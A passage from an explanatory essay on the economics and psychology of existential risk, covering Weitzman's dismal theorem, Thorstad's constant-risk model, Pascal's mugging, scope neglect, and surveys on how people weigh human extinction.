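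Paying for one project leaves people less able to pay for the next, but this effect is small when the projects are cheap. Shulman and Thornley's package, for example, would cost about $120 per American a year. The effect would be large if governments acted on Jones's figure of 15.8 per cent for AI and then on similar calculations for nuclear war and pandemics.

Martin and Pindyck's main model deals with disasters that leave people poorer. When a disaster would leave nobody alive, projects to prevent disasters can affect each other in the opposite way. Suppose humanity faces two dangers this century, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving both is 25 per cent. Removing one danger raises it to 50 per cent, a gain of 25 points. Removing the other as well raises it to 100 per cent, a gain of 50 points. The second project is worth twice as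 much once the first has succeeded, because the people it saves no longer face the other danger. An analyst who assessed either project alone would count only the 25-point gain.

### How much a safer century is worth

The same reasoning applies to dangers that follow one another in time. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that humanity often gains surprisingly little by surviving this century if it faces the same risk in the next.

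In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Someone who survives the present century can expect humanity to last 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. Removing the risk for this century alone raises the chance of surviving it by r. The gain is therefore

r × 1/r = 1 century.

The gain from removing the risk for one century does not depend on the size of the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, removing it for one century adds 0.2 × 5, or one century, to humanity's expected future. If it is 1 per cent, the gain is 0.01 × 100, which is also one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century in both cases.

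This is awkward for people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also means humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. A cut of one percentage point is worth a century when the risk is 1 per cent, but a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent.

Defenders of the larger figures usually reply that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through a dangerous period, after which better technology, wiser institutions or settlements on other planets will make it much safer. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, surviving this century leads to an expected 1,000 further centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth 200 of them. Even someone who gives this scenario only a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise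 expects the risk to stay at 20 per cent, should value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries.

Thorstad accepts that a large and lasting fall in risk would restore much of the value, but he thinks people need good reasons to expect one. A modest fall would not be enough, because if the later risk were 5 per cent a century, removing the present risk would be worth only four centuries. New technology might also go on creating dangers as fast as it removes them. Nobody can observe the risk in the year 3000, so the astronomical figures depend on a probability with even less evidence behind it than those for the next decade.

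Another reply is that some measures would keep reducing risk for centuries. If a treaty or an invention halved the risk in every century, from 20 to 10 per cent, humanity could expect to survive for nine more centuries instead of four. Later centuries may also be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or lives will be better. If the second century were worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a 20 per cent risk for one century would be worth five times as much as the present century, a real improvement but still far from astronomical.

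Thorstad's argument concerns the value of the distant future, so it doesn't reduce the value of saving people who are already alive. One century of human life is also a very large benefit by any ordinary standard. A government that accepted his assumption of constant risk, and doubted that anything could permanently lower that risk, would still have Shulman and Thornley's reasons to prepare for a pandemic, but much less reason to build a refuge for survivors.

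## Fat tails and the dismal theorem

An analyst can usually ignore outcomes that are rare enough. For example, a flood that comes once in a million years would be terrible, but leaving it out of the analysis barely changes the estimated value of a flood wall. The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this shortcut fails for some catastrophes, because the most extreme outcomes can matter more than everything else in the calculation, however unlikely they are.

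### How doubt fattens a tail

Suppose forecasters assume that outcomes follow a bell curve, and they estimate its spread, measured by the standard deviation. An outcome five standard deviations worse than expected then has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the true spread is three times their estimate, the chance of the same outcome rises to about 1 in 210, almost entirely because their estimate may be wrong. Model uncertainty had the same effect on the collider reviews.

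In practice, forecasters have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and they can't completely rule out that it is much larger than their estimate. If they average over the possible spreads in a standard way, the bell curve becomes Student's t-distribution. The table shows the difference for a forecaster with five observations.

| Distance beyond the expected outcome | Chance if the spread is known | Chance if the spread is estimated |
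|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 in 44 | 1 in 17 |
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 270 |
| 10 units | about 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 3,600 |

The second curve has a fat tail: probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman defines a tail as fat if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Extreme events are rare, so people have few observations of them. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number turns the curve back into a bell curve.

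### Why the value becomes infinite

An extra $100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often represent this with the formula

U(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1 − η),

where U is a person's utility, or well-being, c is their consumption and η (eta) is their relative risk aversion. An extra unit of consumption is then worth c^(−η). With η = 2, a common choice, it is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99 per cent.

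Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. If today's consumption is 1 and we leave out discounting, the answer is the average of c^(−η) over all possible futures. His "dismal theorem" says that this average is infinite if:

- relative risk aversion stays above zero however poor people become, and nothing limits how poor they can become;
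- the logarithm of future consumption has a known centre but an unknown spread, s;
- before looking at any data, people give each possible spread a weight proportional to 1/s^k, where k is some fixed number, so that they rule out no spread, however large;
- they have only a finite number of observations, n.

The proof is a race between two quantities. After n observations, the weight on very large spreads falls roughly like 1/s^(n+k). Now take an outcome z units below the centre. Consumption there is proportional to e^(−sz), so an extra unit is worth an amount proportional to e^(ηsz). Multiplying the weight by the value gives

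e^(ηsz) ÷ s^(n+k).

As s grows, the exponential in the numerator eventually outgrows any power of s in the denominator, so the average is infinite. Extra observations raise n, so the exponential overtakes the denominator at a larger s, but the average is still infinite.

With five observations and η = 2, for example, a fall of 20 in the logarithm of consumption is about 32 times less likely than a fall of 10, but an extra unit of consumption would be worth 485 million times as much after the larger fall. Even the smaller fall would leave the average American with about $4 a year. Nobody could live on that, so the infinity comes from futures in which the formula assumes that people are still alive and consuming.

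### When the total stays finite

A fat tail doesn't always produce an infinite loss. Suppose the harm from T degrees of warming, multiplied by its probability, is proportional to T^(−p). Adding this up from 1 degree to X degrees gives

∫ T^(−p) dT = (1 − X^(1−p)) ÷ (p − 1),

or the natural logarithm of X if p is exactly 1. The table shows what happens as X increases. (The temperatures are absurd, but they make the pattern clear.)

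| p | X = 100 | X = 10,000 | X = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | 1,998 |

The total settles down only if p is greater than 1. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, uses this fact to find out when the expected loss from climate change is finite. He assumes that at high temperatures the probability of T degrees of warming falls like T^(−g), and consumption falls like T^(−γ). A larger g means a thinner tail, and a larger γ (gamma) means steeper damage. For η above 1, the loss of utility then grows like T^(γ(η−1)). Multiplying by the probability gives T^(−p) with p = g − γ(η − 1), so the expected loss is finite only if

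g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

Millner takes γ = 2 from DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, and g = 2 from a simple theory of how warming causes further warming. The condition becomes 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), which holds only if η is below 1.5. With η = 2, p is zero, so each further degree adds as much expected loss as the last, and the total is infinite. Millner suspects that damage rises more steeply with temperature than it does in DICE. Weitzman later estimated γ at about 6.7, which would lower the limit on η to 1.15.

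### Putting a price on civilisation

Weitzman restored a finite answer by setting a floor under consumption, D (for "death"), so he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. The floor depends on what he calls the "VSL-like parameter", λ (lambda), the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. This parameter resembles the value of a statistical life, which was about 167 years' income in the American figures. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 puts it at about 1 per cent of today's consumption and a λ of 1,000 at about 0.1 per cent.

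In his model with η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of destruction is λq ÷ (1 + λq). If λ is measured in years of consumption, as the VSL is here, this is a share of one year's consumption.

| λ | To remove a 0.5% chance | To remove a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

Weitzman himself gives the 83 per cent figure. He hopes to know λ to within a factor of ten at best, and that range could mean giving up as little as a third of a year's consumption or as much as 83 per cent.

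Better surveys are unlikely to solve this. Economists can observe what people pay for smoke alarms, but they have no comparable data on what civilisations would pay to avoid their own destruction. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, adds that it is unclear whether a civilisation is worth the sum of the lives in it or something more. That is partly a moral question, so more data on wages and smoke alarms would not answer it.

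Frank describes a study by Simon Dietz that avoids choosing λ by capping the possible loss at 99 per cent of consumption. Dietz put the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $224 and $445, depending on future emissions and on how he valued future consumption. The American government had used the same model to estimate about $43, but with a higher discount rate, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Accounting for catastrophe clearly affected the estimate, but so did the level at which Dietz set the cap.

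### Infinite at the margin, finite in total

Several economists objected that the theorem is little help in deciding how many units to send to the future, because it gives the value of only the *first* extra unit. Horowitz and Lange's *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty* (2014) shows that the best amount to spend on protection is finite where Weitzman's measure applies.

An invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that people in the future will have nothing, and otherwise they will be as rich as we are. With η = 2, the first tiny amount we store for them is infinitely valuable, because it might go to somebody with nothing. Once we have stored a reasonable amount, nobody can be that poor, so storing a little more is worth much less. The best amount to store is about 13 per cent of our consumption, or about 0.6 per cent if the chance of their having nothing is one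 in a million.

In *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, Karp (2009) also rejects the claim that the risk of catastrophe overwhelms discounting. According to Millner, Karp found in a simple example that the best transfer was about as sensitive to people's impatience as to the chance of disaster.

Millner accepts the objection's mathematics but not its conclusion. The objection assumes that people can send goods to the future with certainty. Climate policy can't guarantee that, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, and cutting emissions only changes the probabilities of different outcomes. If the tail stays fat enough under every policy, the expected loss is infinite whatever governments do.

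William Nordhaus, the economist who developed DICE, points out in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem contains no policies to choose between. For instance, if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts would give a government no reason to prefer one policy to another, however bad they were.

The stored-goods argument is less useful for extinction than it looks. Stored grain can't help anyone if everyone is dead, so the only useful investment is in lowering the chance of extinction. The value of lowering it depends on how bad extinction is, so we again face the problem of choosing λ.

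### Was the tail ever that fat?

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It considered 2 to 4.5°C likely but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman combined 22 studies cited by the IPCC and estimated about a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C.

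Weitzman then allowed for extra greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost and warmer soils. His simple formula gives warming as 1.2 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the strength of the feedbacks. Warming of 7°C corresponds to an f of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 to f for the extra gases raises the warming to 11.5°C, and the same addition raises 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded these results to a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

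Nordhaus considered the method flawed because averaging the upper limits of a weak study and a strong one exaggerates the uncertainty that remains once their evidence is combined. He used ancient air trapped in Antarctic ice to argue for a ceiling of about 12°C. Weitzman replied to an earlier version of these criticisms in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), saying that the studies were mostly different models, not repeated measurements from one model. He added that he would still find the numbers disturbing if the 5 per cent chance were really 2 per cent.

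Later evidence has made the highest values look less likely. In 2013 the IPCC put the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C at no more than 10 per cent. Its 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave at least a 90 per cent chance that sensitivity lies between 2 and 5°C. Weitzman's starting figure of 7°C is therefore too high by present standards. The IPCC's ranges can't directly replace his 10 and 20°C figures, because the ranges don't include all the slow releases of carbon that he added.

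The theorem doesn't depend on those figures, and Millner examines two deeper objections to the fat tail. The first is that Weitzman built it in through the weight he gave to large spreads before seeing any data, whereas another standard way of representing ignorance gives a thin tail. The second, a physical objection, is that the planet takes much longer to reach its final temperature if climate sensitivity is very high, so warming by any particular date may have a limit even if the eventual warming does not.

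Millner thinks both objections succeed against the theorem as Weitzman stated it but miss his broader point. Many climate models assume that people would still consume something at any temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. If consumption could instead fall to zero at some temperature that the planet has any chance of reaching, the expected loss is again infinite for η of 1 or more, even without a fat tail. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that the expected harm can also grow without limit if damage subtracts directly from well-being and the right discount rate might be close to zero.

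Nordhaus also measured how fat the tail has been in practice, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Drops of more than half over a decade made up about 1 per cent of his observations, but frequency fell quickly as the drops got larger. He calculated that a tail like that would produce an infinite value only if η were at least 4. (His exponent seems to describe cumulative probabilities, in which case the threshold is 3, still above the usual 2.) This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but much weaker evidence about a global collapse, because every country in the sample still had other countries to trade with or ask for help.

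### How bad is having nothing?

The criticism Millner finds convincing is that the utility formula, with η above 1, treats having nothing as infinitely bad. In Nordhaus's example, someone who took the formula literally would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody behaves like that, and it's hard to see why a government should.

Millner suggests a similar formula in which utility falls only to a finite minimum when consumption reaches zero. This removes the infinity, even with a fat tail, and outcomes below some level of probability stop affecting which policy is best. That level depends on how low the minimum is. In one of his examples, raising the parameter that sets the minimum from 0.001 to 1 changes the value of an extra unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the choice of parameter matters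 much less. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of repair, and said that removing the infinity leaves a large number whose size depends on assumptions nobody can check. Millner replies that the number isn't even large with sensible choices, though neither of them can measure which choice is right.

Millner also points out that the theorem doesn't account for deaths. Its infinite loss comes from people surviving on almost nothing, but most of them would die in a real catastrophe of that size. He prefers a rule that adds up how far each life is above some minimum standard, so that a few very poor survivors can't outweigh everything else. Under this rule, extinction is a very large but finite loss, since it replaces everyone's well-being with zero.

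### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Weitzman argues that a policymaker who thinks fat and thin tails equally likely should lean towards advice that assumes fat tails, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly following it. This is sensible when the chance of a fat tail is 50 per cent, but if the possible loss has no limit, the same argument applies when the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion.

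Eliezer Yudkowsky named the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to create a trillion happy lives in return. You are almost certain he is lying, but if you value each extra happy life as much as the last, he can raise the number until the expected value of paying him exceeds the value of your wallet.

A limit on utility protects you from the mugger, but it has its own cost. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2021) explain why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Imagine that you are sure to get one more year of happy life. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten if you accept a chance of getting it that is 0.1 per cent smaller, and then repeats the offer. Each trade looks like a good one. After 20,000 trades, you have about a 1 in 490 million chance of an unimaginably long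 life, and will almost certainly die now. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory leads to one of three responses. The first is to accept every trade, which they call reckless. The second is to refuse at some point, which means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. They call this timid, and a limit on utility implies it. The third is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is still worse than the first, which makes "better than" a very strange relation.

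Tarsney and Wilkinson describe a related problem in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. If the future might be infinite, the expected total value of every option may be infinite or undefined, in which case adding up value does not help in choosing between options.

Many decisions about existential risk don't depend on solving these problems, because several published estimates of the risk are not tiny. Even the superforecasters in the forecasting tournament, the less worried group, put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 slightly above the chance that a given house will catch fire this year. These estimates could be badly wrong, but people consider it reasonable to insure a house against a risk of that size.

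The paradox matters more for dangers such as a collider disaster, or for speculative threats with no known mechanism. Large natural impacts and eruptions fall in between. Their chances are small, but scientists can estimate them from the record of past events, unlike the chance that the mugger is telling the truth. In his reply to Nordhaus, Weitzman rejected the worry that his theorem would leave people paralysed by an endless list of possible disasters. He thought that only about half a dozen others deserved comparison with climate change, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and that each should have its own rough estimate.

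A large risk can still lead to a Pascalian argument if the proposed remedy barely changes it. Someone who accepts the total view could use the number of future lives at stake to justify almost any project with a remote chance of helping. Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention avoids this because it doesn't rely on a tiny cut in risk or on the distant future. Small reductions can also add up. If a thousand laboratories each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by about 0.1 percentage points.

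## Why individuals give little weight to extinction

Economists disagree about how much weight a small chance of extinction deserves, but most people seldom think about the subject and have never tried to work it out. In *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), Jonathan Wiener, the legal scholar who reviewed Posner's *Catastrophe*, argues that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes for both psychological and political reasons.

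### Commons and uncommons

The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource each gain by taking more of it and together use it up. In a fishing village, each crew can profit from an extra net until there are too few fish for anyone. But the villagers can see their catches shrink each season, so they can agree on a quota and lower it if it proves too generous. Wiener accepts that societies can overcome such tragedies if they learn from experience to act together.

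A rare catastrophe may come without warning signs like the shrinking catches that reveal overfishing. People can overlook or misjudge the danger before they consider who should pay to prevent it. A dictator who ruled the whole world would share resources with nobody, and so would face no tragedy of the commons, but could still ignore asteroids. Wiener thinks the best argument for precaution against such risks is that people can't learn about them from experience. Uncertainty alone is a weaker argument, because people can safely learn about many uncertain things, such as a new kind of ladder, by trying them.

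Wiener names three causes of neglect, which he calls the "unavailability heuristic", "mass numbing" and "underdeterrence". The first two are psychological, and the third concerns the weakness of lawsuits and penalties against the largest harms. Experts often think the public worries too much about dangers it has seen in the news, but Wiener says experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes.

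### What nobody has seen

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works well because common events leave more memories than rare ones, but it works badly when the rare events are much larger than the common ones.

A danger that kills 300 people every year and one that kills 300 million people once in a million years both kill an average of 300 people a year. Someone who lives for eighty years will hear about the first danger eighty times, but has a better than 99.99 per cent chance of never hearing that the second has struck. Similarly, Rendall (2022) says in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that the average American is about as likely to die in an asteroid strike as in a plane crash, but that people see plane crashes as the greater threat.

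Matthew Rendall, a political scientist, thinks the same habit leads people to neglect nuclear war. Most people alive today are too young to remember Hiroshima, and in 2019 about a quarter of young Russians could not name a time when anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Many people may have no concrete picture of nuclear war. Extinction is even harder to picture, because no one has seen anything like a world without people.

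A vivid disaster often holds people's attention only for a while. Americans ranked nuclear war among the most important problems for just a few years in the mid-1980s. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 got people talking about it again, but within months Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. Some researchers think people have a "finite pool of worry", so attention to one danger leaves less for others.

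Even a series of disasters may not prompt adequate preparation. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warning shots, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived.

People may also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that governments increasingly write regulations just after a notorious event, which is often not typical of the problem the rules are meant to solve. A country that had just suffered one pandemic might prepare very well for the same virus but badly for a different one. Wiener also warns that precautions against rare catastrophes need careful analysis, because people could set the wrong priorities or increase one catastrophic risk while reducing another.

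Availability doesn't explain the answers people give when someone asks them about these dangers. If they neglected nuclear war because it seemed improbable, they would give it a low probability. In two online surveys in 2018, however, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. (Rendall notes that fear of terrorism must account for some of this.)

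A better explanation may be that the danger doesn't cross people's minds until a pollster mentions it. Rendall cites research in which 39 per cent of Europeans at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about nuclear war, while 80 per cent at least partly agreed that the prospect frightened them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements.

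### Two hundred thousand birds

Even when people think about a disaster, they may value the harm with little regard to how many it affects, a tendency called scope neglect. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known test of it.

Migrating birds in the United States sometimes land in ponds of waste oil and die. In 1991 Desvousges and colleagues asked 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta how much they would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to cover the ponds. They told 398 people that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, 408 that they would save 20,000, and 399 that they would save 200,000. If people valued every bird equally, the third group would have offered a hundred times as much as the first. The researchers found that offers did not increase with the number of birds saved. The averages usually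 quoted are $80, $78 and $88.

A second experiment was about preventing damage from oil spills. When people named their own sums, those who read about a programme for small spills offered more than those who read about a programme for all spills.

These results warrant caution. Exxon hired the researchers after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, expecting that a survey like this might help decide how much it owed. They say Exxon did not influence their choice of questions. They also discarded 29 per cent of the answers about birds, mostly because people named no sum or objected to some part of the scheme.

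The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already suggested that people respond to such questions by paying for "moral satisfaction". If so, they are buying the feeling of having helped, which needn't depend on the number of birds. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the economist Richard Carson accepts that some surveys show scope neglect but blames their design. People may doubt that the larger scheme would work, or that the smaller scheme is really smaller. If the smaller scheme would buy a habitat to protect two of the five endangered species that live there, people can reasonably assume that all five will benefit.

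Carson also re-examined Kahneman's early evidence, a survey about cleaning up lakes in Ontario. Kahneman and a colleague had written that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in the province than to clean up those in one small area. Carson measured the graph and found they would pay about 50 per cent more. He counts over 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, and argues that scope neglect is not typical of surveys on this subject. He points out that economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of a good thing, but not how much more.

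People could therefore pass Carson's test and still badly undervalue the largest disasters. If they would pay 50 per cent more for each tenfold increase in the number of victims, they would pay only about five times as much to prevent a disaster 10,000 times as deadly.

Research on what Wiener calls mass numbing suggests a similar pattern for human deaths. Rendall describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues in which people judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large. Two is the cube root of eight, and if the same relationship held at every scale, a war that killed eight billion people would seem only ten times as large as one that killed eight million. One comparison isn't enough to show that it does, but even a much weaker version of the effect would make extinction seem far closer in size to familiar disasters than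 it is.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Numbing affects how people react to the number of deaths, but Parfit thought the worst thing about extinction was the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees. They described three outcomes to participants, namely no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit's figure was 99 per cent, which they lowered to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. They counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

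Some participants read one of four other versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the fourth, that future was very long and better than today "in every conceivable way".

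| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The four samples had 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. In the two public samples and the student sample, the results for every other version differed from those for the plain version by a statistically significant amount, except for the sterility version among Americans.

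Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra result fits this well. People probably feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, so they more easily notice that a whole species would be gone.

Numbing isn't needed to explain the majority's answer to the plain question, however. Anyone who counts only deaths, as an analyst using the VSL does, will find the first difference four times as large as the second. They have the numbers right but have left out the future, either because they forgot it or because they decided it doesn't matter.

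The reminder helps to separate these two groups. It raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Yet even after reading the reminder, half of the British participants and about six in ten Americans still thought the first difference was greater.

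The version with a very good future is harder to interpret as correcting a mistake, because it gave people new information about what they would lose. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be about as good as the present. Those who expected it to be better thought extinction would be worse, and someone who expects centuries of war and poverty does have less reason to regret losing that future.

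### What one person can do

An individual can also have good reasons to ignore extinction. A homeowner who spends an hour learning about sprinklers gets the benefit herself, whereas someone who learns about existential risk gains almost nothing personally.

Suppose an American gives $100 towards Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, which would lower her risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, her $100 lowers it by about 1.4 in 10 trillion. At $14.2 million a life, that reduction is worth about two millionths of a dollar to her and about $640 to all Americans together. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh calls this gap between private and social benefit the core reason individuals underinvest in survival.

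A selfish person with perfect judgement would therefore give nothing to reduce existential risk, and would read about it only if she found it interesting. So ignorance of the subject is not by itself evidence of bias.

People seem to understand how little they can do alone. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how far different actors could reduce the risk. Governments scored 5.8 on average, companies 4.9, and a typical citizen 3.0.

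Individuals' inability to do much about extinction can't fully explain why they give it little weight, because people campaign for other causes that no individual can do much about. Rendall describes a 1980s study of American students. Of those surveyed, 44 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000, and 88 per cent did not expect, or want, to survive one. More than half were involved in causes such as human rights and environmental protection, but only 12 per cent in any issue directly related to the nuclear arms race.

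One difference may be that people see no solution to nuclear war. Surveys show that Americans and Russians would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together but doubt that they will. Rendall also cites research suggesting that people may take a problem seriously only if they believe it has a fairly easy solution.

People can also tell themselves that the problem can be dealt with later. When researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they hadn't named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment and inflation were problems now. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a war next month is only about 1 in 1,200, so putting off the problem for a month seems nearly harmless, but people can reason the same way every month until the war starts.

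### Belief, priority and payment

Coleman and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 and found that most did not think extinction was practically impossible, so that belief can't explain why most people give it little weight. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. About two-thirds in each country said extinction would be bad, fewer than a tenth said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. In one of the American surveys, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

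These figures cast doubt on Wiener's claim that experts are more worried than the public, since the experts' median in the forecasting tournament was only 6 per cent. But the public's estimates seem unstable. Another American group that Coleman and colleagues questioned gave a median estimate of 12 per cent, and in an earlier study by other researchers only 3 per cent of people expected extinction within 100 years.

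People's priorities depend even more on how researchers ask about them. In one American survey, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But the group disagreed strongly. Their rankings of extinction varied more than random rankings would have, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

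The median American believed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risk and thought it should spend 11 per cent. Eleven per cent would be more than $11 trillion a year, hundreds of times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. However, it is easy to be generous in a survey. In the oil-spill experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, 34 per cent of people asked to pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3 per cent of those who named their own sum offered that much.

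The low weight people give to extinction shows most clearly in their priorities. They say that extinction is fairly likely, bad and worth spending money on, but many would deal with other problems first. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China.

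They then tried to change people's minds in two experiments. In the first, some of the 1,000 participants began by considering a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They said how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority, and then answered the same question about extinction. The comparison reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. But when participants then divided limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare and education, the comparison made no significant difference to their choices.

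In the second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. One exercise involved an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. The lesson lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent, but it didn't change the threshold or the priority they gave to extinction.

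Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but the untrained groups in the two experiments differed. On a scale from −3 (other problems) to +3 (preventing extinction), the first group averaged +0.5 and the second −0.7. Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website, two months apart. Before choosing, everyone in the first experiment had considered a danger that would kill the whole world's population. This may explain the difference, in which case context affects priorities more than arithmetic does.

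### Mistakes or different values?

The priority that extinction risk deserves depends on what money can achieve as well as on how many people might die. On expected deaths alone, a threshold of 30 per cent looks absurd, because a 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. But someone who believes in the 5 per cent chance and thinks nothing will lower it should spend the money on hospitals. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may doubt whether anyone can find measures that work, and that they did not examine these doubts closely.

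Coleman and colleagues also recognise that people may care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting the future, or may hold moral views that don't rank outcomes by expected value. People haven't miscalculated if they think society owes more to the homeless than to people who may never be born, or if they accept a person-affecting view and find the deaths of the first 80 per cent of humanity worse than the loss of the remaining 20 per cent.

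In a comment on *Scope insensitivity*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, a reader makes a similar point about the birds, objecting that multiplying by their number isn't obviously the right standard. If birds breed until they fill the available habitat, saving a few may eventually lead to as large a population as saving many. This is a good defence of the shoppers in Atlanta, but it works only because the birds can recover. It would not justify treating the loss of every bird as only slightly worse than the loss of most of them.

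One way to tell a mistake from a difference in values is to see whether people change their answer after considering what they left out. By that test, about a quarter of the British participants in Schubert and colleagues' study seem to have overlooked the future, since reminding them of it shifted the result by that much. The half who still disagreed with Parfit probably have different values or different expectations about the future. A stronger test would give people time to discuss the question and ask them again some weeks later.

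Biases still matter for people who reject Parfit's view. Someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to prevent eight billion deaths, and numbing would lead that person to undervalue those lives too. But the surveys suggest that campaigners would gain little by persuading people that extinction is more likely than they think, because many already believe it is likely enough to worry about. They might respond better to a specific measure they expect to work, especially one that would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic, such as a stock of good protective masks.

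## Why markets and governments may undersupply protection

Households can buy their own masks, but most protection against existential risks, such as telescopes that search for asteroids or treaties on laboratory safety, has to come from governments and large organisations. These bodies have their own reasons to do too little, even when their leaders understand the danger well.

### A good bargain without a buyer

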